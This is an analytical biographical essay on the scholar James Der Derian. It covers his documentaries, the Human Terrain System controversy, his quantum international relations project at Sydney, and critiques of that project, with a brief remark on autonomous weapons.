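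### *Virtual Y2K* and *After 9/11*

Der Derian made his first three documentaries with the brothers David and Michael Udris, Brown graduates who ran a production company in Providence. They had learned filmmaking by taking home the university's equipment, which they were paid to maintain.

*Virtual Y2K* documents the 1999 conference at which Nash and Ignatieff spoke. Der Derian wanted to avoid the usual academic format of a single meeting followed by a book. The conference took place two months before the turn of the millennium, when many expected computers to fail, and brought together more than two dozen people, including officers, computer scientists and the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier. In its call for the conference, the Watson Institute asked what a "virtual accident" would look like. The question came from Virilio, who held that every technology brings its own kind of accident.

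*After 9/11* (2003), a forty-five-minute film, grew out of conferences and art installations that Watson held after the attacks. One of these was probably *911+1: The Perplexities of Security*, an exhibition that opened at the institute on 8 September 2002, according to Brown University (2002). The film cuts between news footage and lectures to follow the United States from the attacks to the invasion of Iraq. Schwartzapfel called it an "unsettling montage". Watson showed it at a Providence cinema on the third anniversary of the attacks.

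### *Human Terrain*

The third film grew out of a Watson project on the military's interest in cultural awareness, which Der Derian, the anthropologist Catherine Lutz and their colleague Keith Brown set up in 2004. Der Derian and the Udrises twice filmed exercises in a mock Iraqi village in the Mojave, where a soldier mistook Michael Udris's camera for a grenade launcher and shot him in the ear with a paintball.

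The Army published a new counterinsurgency manual in 2006 that made knowledge of local society central to fighting insurgents. The Human Terrain System followed in 2007. It placed social scientists with combat brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan, where they interviewed local people and advised commanders on matters such as tribal structure, politics and economic development.

The Army argued that commanders who understood the people around them would need to use lethal force less often. Its mission statement for the programme also ruled out any part in lethal targeting. The first claim makes sense, because a unit that cannot tell a local feud from an insurgent attack is likely to shoot the wrong people. The second was harder to guarantee, because a social scientist who declined to pick targets still could not control what a brigade later did with the information.

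The American Anthropological Association condemned the programme in November 2007 as "a problematic application of anthropological expertise". Its executive board argued, among other things, that people in a war zone cannot freely refuse to answer questions from someone who arrives with armed soldiers, and that their answers might help the military select targets. Lutz's objection in the film is more political. She says the idea of helping is seductive, and that anthropologists should first ask whom they would be helping, and to do what. She would object to a programme that met every ethical rule if the war itself was wrong.

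#### Michael Bhatia

Michael Bhatia came to Watson as a visiting fellow for 2006–07. He had graduated from Brown in 1999, worked with the United Nations and aid groups in East Timor and Kosovo, and done months of fieldwork in Afghanistan for an Oxford doctorate on why combatants fought. He commented on early cuts of the film, suggested people to interview and attended conferences for Der Derian. He probably first met the directors of the Human Terrain System at one of these conferences, held at the US Air Force's Air University. He came back from it with notes on speakers who described empathy as a weapon and proposed a "Manhattan Project of the human sciences".

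The Watson Institute did not renew Bhatia's fellowship, mostly because it was changing its leadership. He joined the programme and went to eastern Afghanistan with the 82nd Airborne Division. He wrote to colleagues that he took no part in covert work, targeting or interrogation, and that with the right people the programme could save both Afghan and American lives. In May 2008 a roadside bomb killed him in Khost province. He was on his way to mediate a dispute between tribes, according to the film's synopsis, which Geographical Imaginations reproduces.

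Bhatia's death changed the film. The directors went back to footage Der Derian had shot of him at an anthropologists' meeting, and his family gave them access to his field recordings and journals. On one recording, Bhatia is with soldiers handing out deworming pills to sheep farmers. He asks a man whether he belongs to the enemy, meaning the Taliban, and the man answers yes. The exchange shows how little separated research from intelligence, whatever Bhatia intended. In the film, Bhatia himself wonders whether a researcher could withhold such information or whether that was "just naïve".

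David Udris worried that the film would treat an Ivy League graduate's death as more important than the deaths of Iraqis, Afghans and ordinary soldiers. The finished film does have this problem, since it follows Bhatia's family and friends in far more detail than any Afghan. Der Derian was also unusually close to his subject. He had invited Bhatia to Brown and sent him to the Air University conference. He told Schwartzapfel that he felt "a partial responsibility" for Bhatia's death, though he did not want to reduce it to one cause.

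#### Reception

*Human Terrain: War Becomes Academic* won the Audience Award at the Festival dei Popoli in Florence in November 2009. The published comments are favourable, though many come from the publicity of its distributor, Bullfrog Films, which quotes the anthropologist Catherine Besteman as saying that the film raised questions about both the programme and "war as a tool of international engagement". Schwartzapfel thought the film drew its power from the lack of clear answers about why Bhatia went and whether he should have gone.

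Der Derian has kept to that position. In a lecture quoted on Human Terrain's website, he linked the programme to his book and warned of "unintended and tragic consequences" when war "goes virtual and cultural in the name of justice". But in 2016, two years after the Army closed the programme, he said that both camps had claimed to be the real critical thinkers. Academics called any dialogue with the military complicity in a war crime, while people in the military said they were bringing in outsiders to understand the other side, reduce casualties and build schools. He was impatient with scholars who thought the word "critical" put them beyond criticism.

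### *Project Z*

By 2010 Der Derian was thinking about how a local accident becomes a worldwide crisis. While he and the Udrises prepared to show *Human Terrain* in Britain that June, they kept stopping to watch live pictures of oil pouring into the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon well. He told Schwartzapfel that the media now helped to produce such events as well as reporting them, and he asked whether the Rwandan genocide would have happened without hate radio.

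The answer is almost certainly yes. Broadcasters urged their listeners to kill Tutsi, but soldiers, militias and local officials organized much of the killing, so the media accelerated it but did not start it.

Der Derian took up the idea of the global event in *Project Z: The Final Global Event*, which he made with Phillip Gara. The film premiered at the DOK Leipzig festival in 2012. E-International Relations dates it to 2015, which is probably when a distributor released it. By then Der Derian had left Brown for Sydney and was working on a film about quantum technology.

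## The Sydney chair, quantum research and present role

### The centre and the chair

Der Derian went to Sydney for an interview "on something of a lark", he told E-International Relations, and found "the best colleagues in the best city on the planet". In January 2013 he took up the University of Sydney's Michael Hintze Chair of International Security and became director of its Centre for International Security Studies (CISS).

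The university had created both in July 2006, according to the University of Sydney's *Probing the peace and security implications of quantum innovation* (2016). Michael Hintze, a Sydney graduate who became a hedge fund manager, provided the money. The University of Sydney's *Lord Michael Hintze AM* states that he studied physics and pure mathematics before engineering, rose to captain in the Australian Army, and received a life peerage in 2022. Alan Dupont was the first to hold the chair. The Lowy Institute's *Commentary in The Australian* describes his twenty-five years in government as an army officer, defence intelligence analyst and diplomat. Der Derian came to the post as a critic of the military, though he had many friends serving in it.

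The centre's research covers six areas, from biosecurity to gender, and other people lead most of them. Der Derian's influence is easiest to see in the centre's projects. The University of Sydney's *Our projects* describes a new version of the Global Media Project he had run at Brown, with plans for a media lab at Sydney and later a network of universities. CISS also began holding forums with foreign consulates in 2017. At one in March 2018, Der Derian discussed the Indo-Pacific with a group that included a national security adviser to Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister.

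### The origins of Project Q

His main work at Sydney has been on quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and smaller things. The two ideas that matter most here are *superposition* and *entanglement*. A particle in superposition is in a combination of possible states, and a measurement finds only one of them. Entangled particles share a single state, so measurements on them are more strongly correlated than any ordinary link could explain, even when the particles are far apart.

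Der Derian's interest in quantum ideas long predated his job in Sydney. In an E-International Relations review of the book Der Derian later edited with Alexander Wendt, Chengxin Pan traces this interest to the introduction to *The Virilio Reader* (1998). Der Derian said that he became confident enough to write about quantum ideas after a year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a stay at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. He also admitted that the "virtual theory" he had offered IR scholars around 2000 was quantum thinking in disguise, "as it turned out, not very successfully!"

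He disguised it because of what he called a "quantum taboo" for non-physicists, which he blamed partly on the Sokal hoax. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal got a cultural studies journal to publish a parody that drew political lessons from quantum gravity. After that, any social theorist who mentioned quantum physics risked ridicule.

As the best-known constructivist in IR, Wendt made the subject somewhat safer to study. He had been interested in it since 2001, when he found *The Quantum Society* in a Chicago shop's remainder bin. He published *Quantum Mind and Social Science* in 2015, and also joined Der Derian's project as a co-investigator.

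By 2014 Der Derian was working on a project and short documentary called *War and Diplomacy in a Quantum Age*, according to his Cyber Dialogue profile. The project became Project Q. The University of Sydney dates the first stage to 2014–16, but its *Carnegie Corporation awards funding to quantum project* (2019) gives 2015 as the start, perhaps because the Carnegie Corporation of New York began funding the project that year. Carnegie had contributed US$1.2 million by 2019.

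In the first stage, Der Derian and his colleagues asked what quantum mechanics meant for how people think about peace and security. From 2017 to 2019 they assessed the risks and benefits of particular technologies. In the last stage, from 2019 to 2024, they updated the research and turned it into publications, events and a film.

### Physicists and officers at the quarantine station

Der Derian held several of the project's symposia at Sydney's former quarantine station in Manly, which he compared to the island in the television series *Lost*. Participants in the third, in February 2016, included the Chinese quantum physicist Chao-Yang Lu, the Israeli military historian Azar Gat, the British biologist Johnjoe McFadden and the American artist Alexa Meade. Officers also attended because, as Der Derian put it, the Royal Australian Navy "has a thing for quantum". Jairus Grove, a political scientist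 at the University of Hawaii, lectured on the quantum nature of global terrorism. At a round table on Wendt's book, biologists and physicists argued both for and against the idea that quantum effects can survive in the brain.

The fourth symposium, in February 2018, was more practical. The University of Sydney's *Strange physics* lists the speakers at the symposium's public forum, which Der Derian chaired. They included Michael Biercuk, who ran a quantum laboratory at Sydney; Toby Walsh, an artificial intelligence researcher; and Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. More than 220 people had taken part in the project by 2019.

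In *Making the Case for Quantum International Relations* (2022), Stephen Del Rosso, a former diplomat at Carnegie, explained why the foundation funded the project. He wrote that most social scientists explain past events, and that Carnegie wanted some of them to think about a technology before it arrived. He compared his twenty-eight-hour flight for the 2016 symposium to the road to Damascus. He wrote twice in the *Chronicle of Philanthropy* urging other foundations to join in, with little success. His essay is a chapter in the book that Carnegie's grant paid for, so it is better evidence of the funder's motives than of the project's quality.

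That book is *Quantum International Relations: A Human Science for World Politics* (2022), which Der Derian edited with Wendt. It grew out of a 2020 special issue of the journal *Security Dialogue*. In the issue's opening article, *'Quantizing international relations'*, Der Derian and Wendt (2020) proposed that both quantum theory and quantum technology have "profound implications" for the field. These are separate claims, and the evidence for them differs greatly. Del Rosso himself noted that people who study quantum minds and people who study quantum machines hardly cite each other and tend to doubt each other's bolder claims.

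### Quantum technology and security

Der Derian calls the coming technologies "QC3I", for quantum computing, communications, control and intelligence. The name echoes the military's "C3I", for command, control, communications and intelligence. The best-known danger is to encryption. Much of the internet has relied on RSA, a code that is safe only as long as nobody can find the prime factors of very large numbers. An ordinary computer would take far too long to do this. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly, which would let whoever built one first read secrets protected by RSA.

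In *Quantum technologies*, an article for general readers, Der Derian and his colleague Stuart Rollo (2024) warned that countries with quantum technology could gain new advantages over those without it. They added the examples of a Chinese communications network nearly 5,000 kilometres long and of sensors that detect tiny changes in magnetic and gravitational fields and might therefore find submarines. Australia was then planning to buy nuclear submarines, its largest military investment ever.

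The general claim is sound, but Der Derian and Rollo overstate some of the details. They write that quantum communication can be "completely secure". Physics protects the exchange of keys along each link, but the Chinese network passes its keys through relay stations, where an intruder could read them. Submarines are hard to detect magnetically because the signal falls with roughly the cube of the distance, so a sensor has to be eight times as sensitive to double its range. The United States published its first standards for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers in August 2024, a month after the article. This encryption runs on ordinary computers, so a country can defend itself without quantum technology of its own, though it cannot protect messages that a rival has already copied.

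Der Derian's favourite precedent for quantum technology is the atomic bomb. He argues that physicists and governments built it before considering the consequences, and that this time the debate should start early. But Niels Bohr lobbied Churchill and Roosevelt for international control of atomic energy in 1944, a year before Hiroshima, and their governments ignored his warning. An early debate is still worth having, but the precedent suggests that it will achieve little unless the people building the technology have a reason to listen.

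#### The 2016 forecast

In February 2016 Der Derian said that the estimated wait for operational quantum computing, communication and intelligence had fallen from thirty years to "5 or 10 at the maximum", and the ten-year limit passed in February 2026.

Der Derian did not define "operational". On the loosest reading, his forecast came true within three months, when IBM let the public use a five-qubit processor over the internet in May 2016. (A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, and can be in a superposition of 0 and 1.) That reading would make the forecast trivial. A better test is whether a quantum computer can decrypt RSA messages, a power he stressed in the same interview.

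By that standard he was wrong about computing. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in May 2025 that breaking a standard RSA key would take just under a million qubits and less than a week. The largest general-purpose machines at the time had little more than a thousand qubits. By late 2026 nobody had publicly shown a machine that could break such a key. Der Derian and Rollo had become more cautious by 2024, when they wrote that quantum computers might "eventually" break today's codes.

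But he was right about the direction. In 2019 Gidney and a colleague had put the requirement at twenty million qubits, so the estimated requirement fell sharply in six years. Google also showed in 2024 that it could reduce errors by adding more qubits, which engineers need to do before they can build a large machine. His forecast was most accurate on communication, since China was running quantum links between cities well before the deadline.

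### Whether world politics is quantum

Der Derian also claims that quantum ideas describe world politics better than the Newtonian ones most scholars use without noticing. He complains that IR still treats states as billiard balls that collide and rebound predictably, which leaves out everything that mediates between states, as well as the companies, movements and armed groups that now act across borders. He calls the world "heteropolar", meaning that very different kinds of actors can use networks to have effects at every level from the street to the international system.

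The University of Sydney's *International Relations goes quantum* (2020) draws three comparisons with quantum physics. A single video can set off protests around the world, which resembles entanglement. Constant media coverage changes the events it covers, as measurement changes the state of a particle. Money is both an abstract number and an object people own, as light is both a wave and a particle.

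It is often unclear how literally Der Derian means this. In 2016 he said he believed that global media "have produced very real quantum effects". In the introduction to the 2022 book, he and Wendt write more cautiously of "quantum-like phenomena". Physicists can look for real quantum effects, but if the effects are only quantum-like, the vocabulary is useful only if it helps scholars see something they would otherwise miss.

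#### The objection from physics

Wendt makes the literal case most fully, arguing that consciousness is a quantum process and that human beings are "walking wave functions". A wave function is the mathematical description of all the states in which a system might be found. Der Derian has not developed this argument himself, but he said in 2016 that he expected research on quantum consciousness to "bear fruit for the social sciences".

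Waldner (2017), in *Schrödinger's Cat and the Dog That Didn't Bark*, replied that the large-scale world filters out quantum effects through decoherence. When a particle in superposition interacts with the air, light or molecules around it, it becomes entangled with them. Its possible states then stop interfering with one another, and ordinary probability describes what an observer will find. Engineers struggle to prevent this even for a few qubits. In the 2022 book, the physicist Shohini Ghose notes that keeping qubits stable can take a room full of equipment and temperatures colder than outer space. Preventing decoherence would be harder still in a warm, wet brain or in something as large as a television audience. Donald (2018), in *We are not walking wave functions*, added that Wendt misunderstands what the quantum state of a large object is.

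Wendt's best evidence comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Der Derian wants IR to drop. In a 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, nearly all players betrayed the other player when they knew that the other had betrayed them, and 84 per cent did so even when they knew that the other had cooperated. By ordinary probability, the figure for players who did not know should fall between these two, but it was only 63 per cent. Some theorists have borrowed the mathematics of quantum mechanics, which adds an interference term that can push the result below both figures. With a suitable value for this term, they get 66 per cent.

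Most researchers who use the mathematics do not think this result shows anything quantum in the brain. Shafir and Tversky had a simpler explanation, that people who do not yet know the other player's choice behave as if their own could influence it.

The philosopher and physicist Karen Barad, whose work Der Derian has cited with interest, offers a response to the problem of decoherence. Barad accepts that quantum effects in social life are negligible, but argues that quantum mechanics is still the correct theory of nature at every scale. Barad concludes that social theorists should stop assuming that the world consists of separate individuals. But physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, so it is a poor basis for choosing one social theory over another.

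Der Derian answers sceptics by pointing out that quantum mechanics also seemed absurd in the 1920s, and that Einstein still found entanglement too "spooky" to be true in 1935. Later experiments proved Einstein wrong. But this precedent weakens Der Derian's argument. John Bell worked out in 1964 what measurements would show if Einstein were right, and experimenters then made those measurements. Nobody has proposed a comparable test for quantum effects in global media.

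#### The objection from borrowed prestige

Other critics suspect what Der Derian calls "science envy". IR scholars have often borrowed from physics (the balance of power is an old example), and a borrowed term can make an ordinary idea sound like a discovery.

He replies that physics and philosophy were never separate, since Bohr and Heisenberg wrote philosophy and the philosophers Bergson and Whitehead wrote about physics. He also distinguishes science from scientism, the belief that only the methods of natural science produce knowledge. Here he disagrees with Bull, his old supervisor. He said he understood Bull's "anti-science polemic of the 1960s", but that Bull and the English School "might have thrown the baby out with the bathwater". He thinks they therefore missed complexity theory, chaos theory and other work on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict from their parts.

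This is a fair criticism of the English School, but it does little to support quantum IR. Chaos theory gives social scientists equations to use, whereas almost none of the contributors to the 2022 book, apart from David Orrell in his chapter on money, use the mathematics of quantum mechanics. Most borrow the vocabulary of physics without the calculations that made it reliable. Bull's complaint about model-builders applies here too, since someone who calls a protest "entangled" with a video can easily forget the assumptions behind the word.

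It is also unclear what the quantum vocabulary adds. Mark Salter's chapter describes how Inuit and Canadian ideas of law and sovereignty coexist in the same place, which he calls a superposition of sovereignty. The description is interesting, but legal scholars have long studied places with more than one legal order. Journalists knew that cameras change events before anyone compared this to measurement in physics. Der Derian himself had already abandoned the billiard-ball model of states in *On Diplomacy*, drawing on Hegel and Marx.

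His collaborators have disagreed about this. In *Bringing the world back in* (2020), Grove asked how quantum thinking should be placed among other kinds of knowledge before anyone called it a revolution. In the book, he shows that several of its key ideas were circulating outside physics at the same time or earlier. Frank Smith, another co-investigator, keeps his chapter on technology separate from quantum social theory. Jon Lindsay argues in his chapter that ordinary political and organizational problems will overwhelm much of quantum computing's potential.

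Der Derian seems to enjoy such disputes. He says the best progress comes from "respectful dissensus", and that quantum approaches will supplement other methods but probably not replace them. Critics have little to object to in that modest claim, but it also leaves less reason to talk of a quantum revolution in IR. Pan praised the book's bold insights but, according to E-International Relations' *Quantum International Relations* page, thought its complexity might limit its influence to readers already convinced.

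### The projects with India and the film

Der Derian has had more success interesting governments. The University of Sydney's *Quantum ethics project awarded DFAT grant* (2021) reported that in April 2021 Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade gave CISS A$800,000 over two years for a project called Quantum Meta-Ethics. The partner was the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in Delhi, where Rajeswari Rajagopalan led the work. The two teams were to bring together officials, soldiers, lawyers, academics and companies and draft "quantum accords" on the ethical use of the technology.

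Der Derian said that the project would look for a consensus on good practice rather than universal rules, since no single ethical framework could fit every actor, technology and stage of development. This is sensible for a technology whose uses are still uncertain. But arms control agreements usually work because they specify exactly what each side may not do, and a loose consensus is hard to enforce.

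The choice of partners is a greater problem. The grant came from an Australian–Indian programme to promote a "free, open and rules-based Indo-Pacific", and China, the region's leading quantum power, was not a partner. An accord to restrain the quantum race would need China. Der Derian's 2016 meeting had at least included a leading Chinese physicist.

Critical Quantum Technology, a follow-up project with the same partner and funder, was meant to turn the findings into a digital book, an online course, a discussion paper for government and a documentary.

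The documentary, *Project Q: War, Peace and Quantum Mechanics*, took about a decade. In 2020 the university expected it in 2021. It played at the Melbourne Documentary Film Festival on 20 July 2024 and had its Sydney premiere at a free screening on 29 October 2025. The Australian Institute of Physics advertised the screening as part of the United Nations' year of quantum science. Physicists co-hosted it, which was a small victory over the "taboo" Der Derian had complained about. He discussed the film afterwards with the journalist Stan Grant.

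### Artificial intelligence

Der Derian has said little about artificial intelligence in its own right. He usually treats it as something that quantum computers will make more powerful. In 2016 he spoke only of the need to "get our heads around the idea of quantum artificial intelligence".

His fullest statement is in the 2024 article with Rollo, where it takes up only a few sentences. They wrote that "quantum AI" was under development for lethal autonomous weapons, and asked whether anyone really wanted swarms of drones fighting without a human in the loop. They also warned that a glitch in such a system could quickly grow from a local incident into a global crisis. Der Derian had made similar arguments about cyberwar. In *The Cyber Age Demands a New Understanding of War*, a Berggruen Institute essay from about 2017, he wrote that networks make it hard to confine a conflict to one place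 or to tell an attack from an accident.

The worry about accidents is reasonable, but it has little to do with quantum physics. Der Derian and Rollo named no weapon that used quantum AI, and the AI systems that spread quickly in the 2020s run on conventional chips. A drone swarm without human control would be just as dangerous with an ordinary processor. Der Derian does not appear to have published anything substantial on AI in 2025 or 2026.

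### His position in 2026

Der Derian was still directing CISS in its twentieth year. Yuting Alina He (2026), in *2026 Michael Hintze Lecture*, reports that Der Derian welcomed the audience to the centre's annual lecture on 3 March 2026, which Hintze also attended. The speaker was Peter Katzenstein of Cornell, a former president of the American Political Science Association. Katzenstein argued that quantum mechanics can help scholars understand uncertainty and interconnection in world politics, and criticized the field's Newtonian assumptions much as Der Derian does. Although Der Derian's own centre had invited Katzenstein, it is notable that someone so prominent in the American mainstream supported an idea that Der Derian once felt he had to disguise.

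The University of Sydney's *Centre for International Security Studies* page still named Der Derian as director in mid-2026.
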